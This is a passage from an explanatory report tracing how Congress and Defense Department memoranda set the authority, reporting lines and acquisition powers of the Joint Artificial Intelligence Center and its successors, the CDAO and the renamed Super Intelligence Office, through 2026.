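Congress did not mention the center in Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which became law in August 2018, almost seven weeks after the memorandum. Like the Senate's draft, the section called for a senior official to coordinate AI work, but it gave the Secretary of Defense a year to choose one instead of the draft's 180 days. Inside Global Tech (2018), another blog by lawyers at Covington, listed the official's duties, which included working with companies and universities and deciding how to classify AI work. The official also had a year to complete a study of AI's past progress and likely future.

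Much of this overlapped with what Patrick Shanahan had told the center to do in June, but Congress softened the official's duties with the words "to the degree practicable". Shanahan signed the memorandum before Section 238 became law, so the Congressional Research Service was wrong to write that the department established the center "pursuant to" that section.

Section 260 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA was devoted to the center. It required a report to Congress twice a year but gave the center no new powers. A year later Congress added three subjects to the report: the center's work on technical standards, the job each service member took after a posting there, and whether such postings helped or harmed careers. Deasy's plan to borrow people from the services and send them back with new skills depended on these postings not harming careers, since ambitious officers avoid postings that might slow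 their promotion.

### The powers of January 2021

Congress went much further in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which became law on 1 January 2021. AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), part of an online archive of AI laws, contains many changes to Section 238. The most visible one made the center's director report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority". The center therefore no longer reported to the CIO, and it gained the access to the Deputy that some of RAND's interviewees had wanted.

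The rule would expire after two years unless the Deputy Secretary decided to continue it and notified the congressional defense committees at least 30 days before it expired, which meant by early December 2022. If it expired, the department could again decide where to place the director. Congress seems to have been trying the arrangement out.

The changes on data were probably more useful day to day. Patrick Shanahan had asked the components for "all reasonable support". Congress now gave the Secretary 180 days to issue regulations that would let the center's director find, use and share the data and AI models of the services and the rest of the department. The official in charge of coordination had to develop standard data formats and reach agreements with every component on the use of its data and models, and Congress deleted the qualifier "to the degree practicable". A service could no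 longer refuse a request for data simply by calling it unreasonable, but it could still argue about the details, because Congress let the director "appropriately reuse" the data without defining "appropriately".

Congress also added to Section 238 a list of what the department's AI activities had to include. The list covered coordination, faster testing and "directly delivering" AI to the armed forces. Groen had just shifted the center's emphasis from direct delivery to helping the services build their own tools. He could do both, but lawmakers apparently did not want the center to stop making products.

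The act also required the Secretary to appoint outside experts to a board of advisors for the center. The board had to meet at least once a quarter and advise on strategy, ethics, recruitment and hardware. Another section gave the department 180 days to assess whether it had enough expertise to tell if its suppliers had developed their AI ethically and responsibly. The ethical principles that Mark Esper had adopted in 2020 were of limited use if the purchasing offices could not check products against them.

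In Section 808, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to delegate an agency head's contracting powers to the center's director, so that the center could buy technology without going through another agency's contracting office (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*). The center also got an acquisition executive and at least ten full-time staff for this work, but the department had to draw those ten from its existing employees. The provision came from the House. The Senate had nothing similar and accepted the House's provision after amending the details, according to the conference note in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*.

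Under the new power, the director could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts from fiscal 2021 to 2025, less than a third of the center's 2020 appropriation. The Secretary had to send Congress a plan and wait 30 days before anyone could use the power. By 15 March 2022, the Secretary also had to demonstrate something bought with it. After 1 October 2025, the director could sign no new contracts under this power, though work on existing ones could continue.

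Even this direct instruction from Congress seems to have needed an internal memorandum to take effect. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) traces the center's acquisition authority to a memorandum that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment issued on 31 August 2021. That left one month in the first fiscal year in which the center could have spent the $75 million.

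Congress did not give the center power to stop a service's project or move its money. It also left the $15 million rule out of these provisions, so that rule still depended on the 2018 memorandum.

### A law that cites the memorandum

To give the center powers, Congress first had to define it, which it did by citing Patrick Shanahan's order. The amended Section 238 defines the center as the one established "pursuant to the memorandum of the Secretary of Defense dated June 27, 2018". Shanahan signed as Deputy Secretary, but this small error probably makes no legal difference, because Congress identified the memorandum by date and title.

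Congress therefore only added duties and powers to a center that the department had created itself. A later Deputy Secretary could in principle have cancelled the memorandum, but the Secretary would then have struggled to comply with the amended section, which required giving the center's director a role in the department's AI work.

The definition ends with the words "or any successor to such Center", so the department could rename the center or merge it into something larger without asking Congress. The new office would keep the center's place in the law.

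### The merger of 2022

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks used that wording within a year. On 8 December 2021 she signed a memorandum creating the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO), effective 1 February 2022. She named the new officer's organization the center's successor and cited Section 238 as the basis for having it report directly to her.

The center was one of several offices that Hicks brought together in the CDAO. The Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, had reported directly to the top of the department and now reported through the CDAO. The Chief Data Officer's staff also moved there. In a second memorandum, dated 1 February 2022, Hicks added Advana, the comptroller's analytics office, "to the extent permitted by current law". DefenseScoop also counts Maven among the programs that went into the CDAO, although Hicks did not name it in either memorandum.

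The CDAO inherited the merged offices' legal authorities, including access to all of the department's data, special hiring rules, and the center's acquisition authority with its conditions intact. Hicks also listed a much broader power than any in the 2018 memorandum. Within its field, the CDAO could exercise all the authority of the Secretary of Defense, except where a statute or executive order limited it, and could specify what support other senior officials and component heads had to provide. It could also request waivers from internal rules, and whoever was responsible for the rule had to answer by a deadline.

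On paper, this largely addressed RAND's complaint that the center lacked authority. But the CDAO's main tasks were to lead policy and strategy, remove obstacles and supply shared infrastructure. The components would still develop and deploy much of the AI, and Hicks did not give the CDAO control of their budgets.

Hicks wanted the office fully operational by 1 June 2022, four months after it opened. Before then, the CDAO had to review who held which powers over data and AI, and the department's administrative director had to prepare a formal charter for her to approve. DefenseScoop reported that the office became fully operational during 2022.

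The Chief Data Officer was harder to place under the CDAO because Congress, in Section 903 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA, had required this official to report to the Secretary and the Deputy through the CIO. Hicks could transfer the Chief Data Officer's staff and declare the officer "operationally aligned" with the CDAO, but she could not remove the CIO from the chain of command. She wrote in both memoranda that they did not supersede any statutory requirement, and told the CDAO to draft a proposal asking Congress to change this one. Until Congress agreed, the Chief Data Officer would work with the CDAO but still formally report through the CIO.

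This mattered little at first because John Sherman, the CIO, was also the acting CDAO, but it could have mattered a lot once two people held the posts and disagreed about who should get a set of data. The center had not raised this problem because Congress had allowed for a successor and had already required the reporting line that Hicks wanted.

### Under Research and Engineering, 2025

On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, signed a memorandum that moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service quotes the memorandum, and a defense official confirmed to MeriTalk that the change took effect immediately. In April 2018 Michael Griffin had expected the center to go under Research and Engineering.

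Feinberg reasoned that research, engineering and deployment would fit together better under one official, and that the department's main AI platforms would have a clearer long-term owner and source of money. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the move would add no layers of review and that the CDAO would continue to carry out its statutory duties. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan agreed, arguing that whatever the intention, the military would hear the message "This isn't a priority."

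By 2025 many of the hard problems in military AI were about testing and engineering, which suited the research office. But the move there also restored the distance from the Deputy Secretary that Congress had tried to remove in 2021.

How the move fitted with the 2021 law is less clear. If Hicks had notified Congress by December 2022 that the direct reporting line should continue, the law required it to continue indefinitely. If she had not, the requirement had lapsed, and the CDAO had since reported to the Deputy only because Hicks and Feinberg preferred it. The Congressional Research Service raised no legal objection to the move and suggested that Congress could impose a reporting line if it wanted one, which makes the second possibility more likely.

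Congress had done that for the Defense Innovation Unit, formerly DIUx. The unit had also spent time under Research and Engineering, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". In the fiscal 2024 NDAA, Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The department later grouped the unit with the CDAO and DARPA under its chief technology officer, who is also the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes the unit as "operationally aligned" under that officer, the same phrase Hicks had used for the Chief Data Officer. This seems to be the department's usual wording when it wants to move an official whose formal superior Congress has fixed.

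The overhaul also put Cameron Stanley in charge of the CDAO. The administration has used "Department of War" as a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025, but the department's legal name stays the same unless Congress changes it.

### The Super Intelligence Office

Official vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged.

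The order defines superintelligence (SI) to include anything federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. The term normally means a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability across nearly every field. The order's definition also covers the center's 2020 model for predicting hot starts in helicopter engines.

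*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still used "AI" in early December.

The Pentagon moved faster than those agencies. On 13 November 2026 it announced that the CDAO was now the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), with a new logo and a website at SI.mil in place of AI.mil. In the announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Stanley called the new name "a clear signal" of the department's direction and said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." The department also promised that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would "continue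 uninterrupted", which suggests that little had changed except the name.

The new website soon drew complaints. The CDAO's earlier site had named a chief of staff, the directors of the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and deputies for warfighting, intelligence, internal business and policy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons would not tell her who was running the Maven Smart System and did not provide a current organization chart. An anonymous source told her that the program's director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, no longer held the job, and suggested that several other senior posts were empty.

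Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, said that reorganizing was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". He and others argued that companies, members of Congress and troops who rely on the software needed to know who was accountable for it. A former military official added that secrecy raised the risk of someone misusing AI in military operations. The CDAO used to publish this basic information, and the department has not explained why it took the names down. The shorter web page does not prove that the office has lost staff or that its programs are in trouble, and the department may have told Congress more than it has told the public.

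Section 238, in the wording that Congress adopted in 2021, still calls the office the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and covers the SIO only as a successor. In June 2026, Representative Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed updating the section through the fiscal 2027 defense bill. His text would put the CDAO, or any successor the Secretary designated, in charge of the department's AI activities. It would also give the office new work on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide range of fields, and require measurable benchmarks for each of the office's duties. The department dropped the CDAO name five months after Harrigan offered the amendment.
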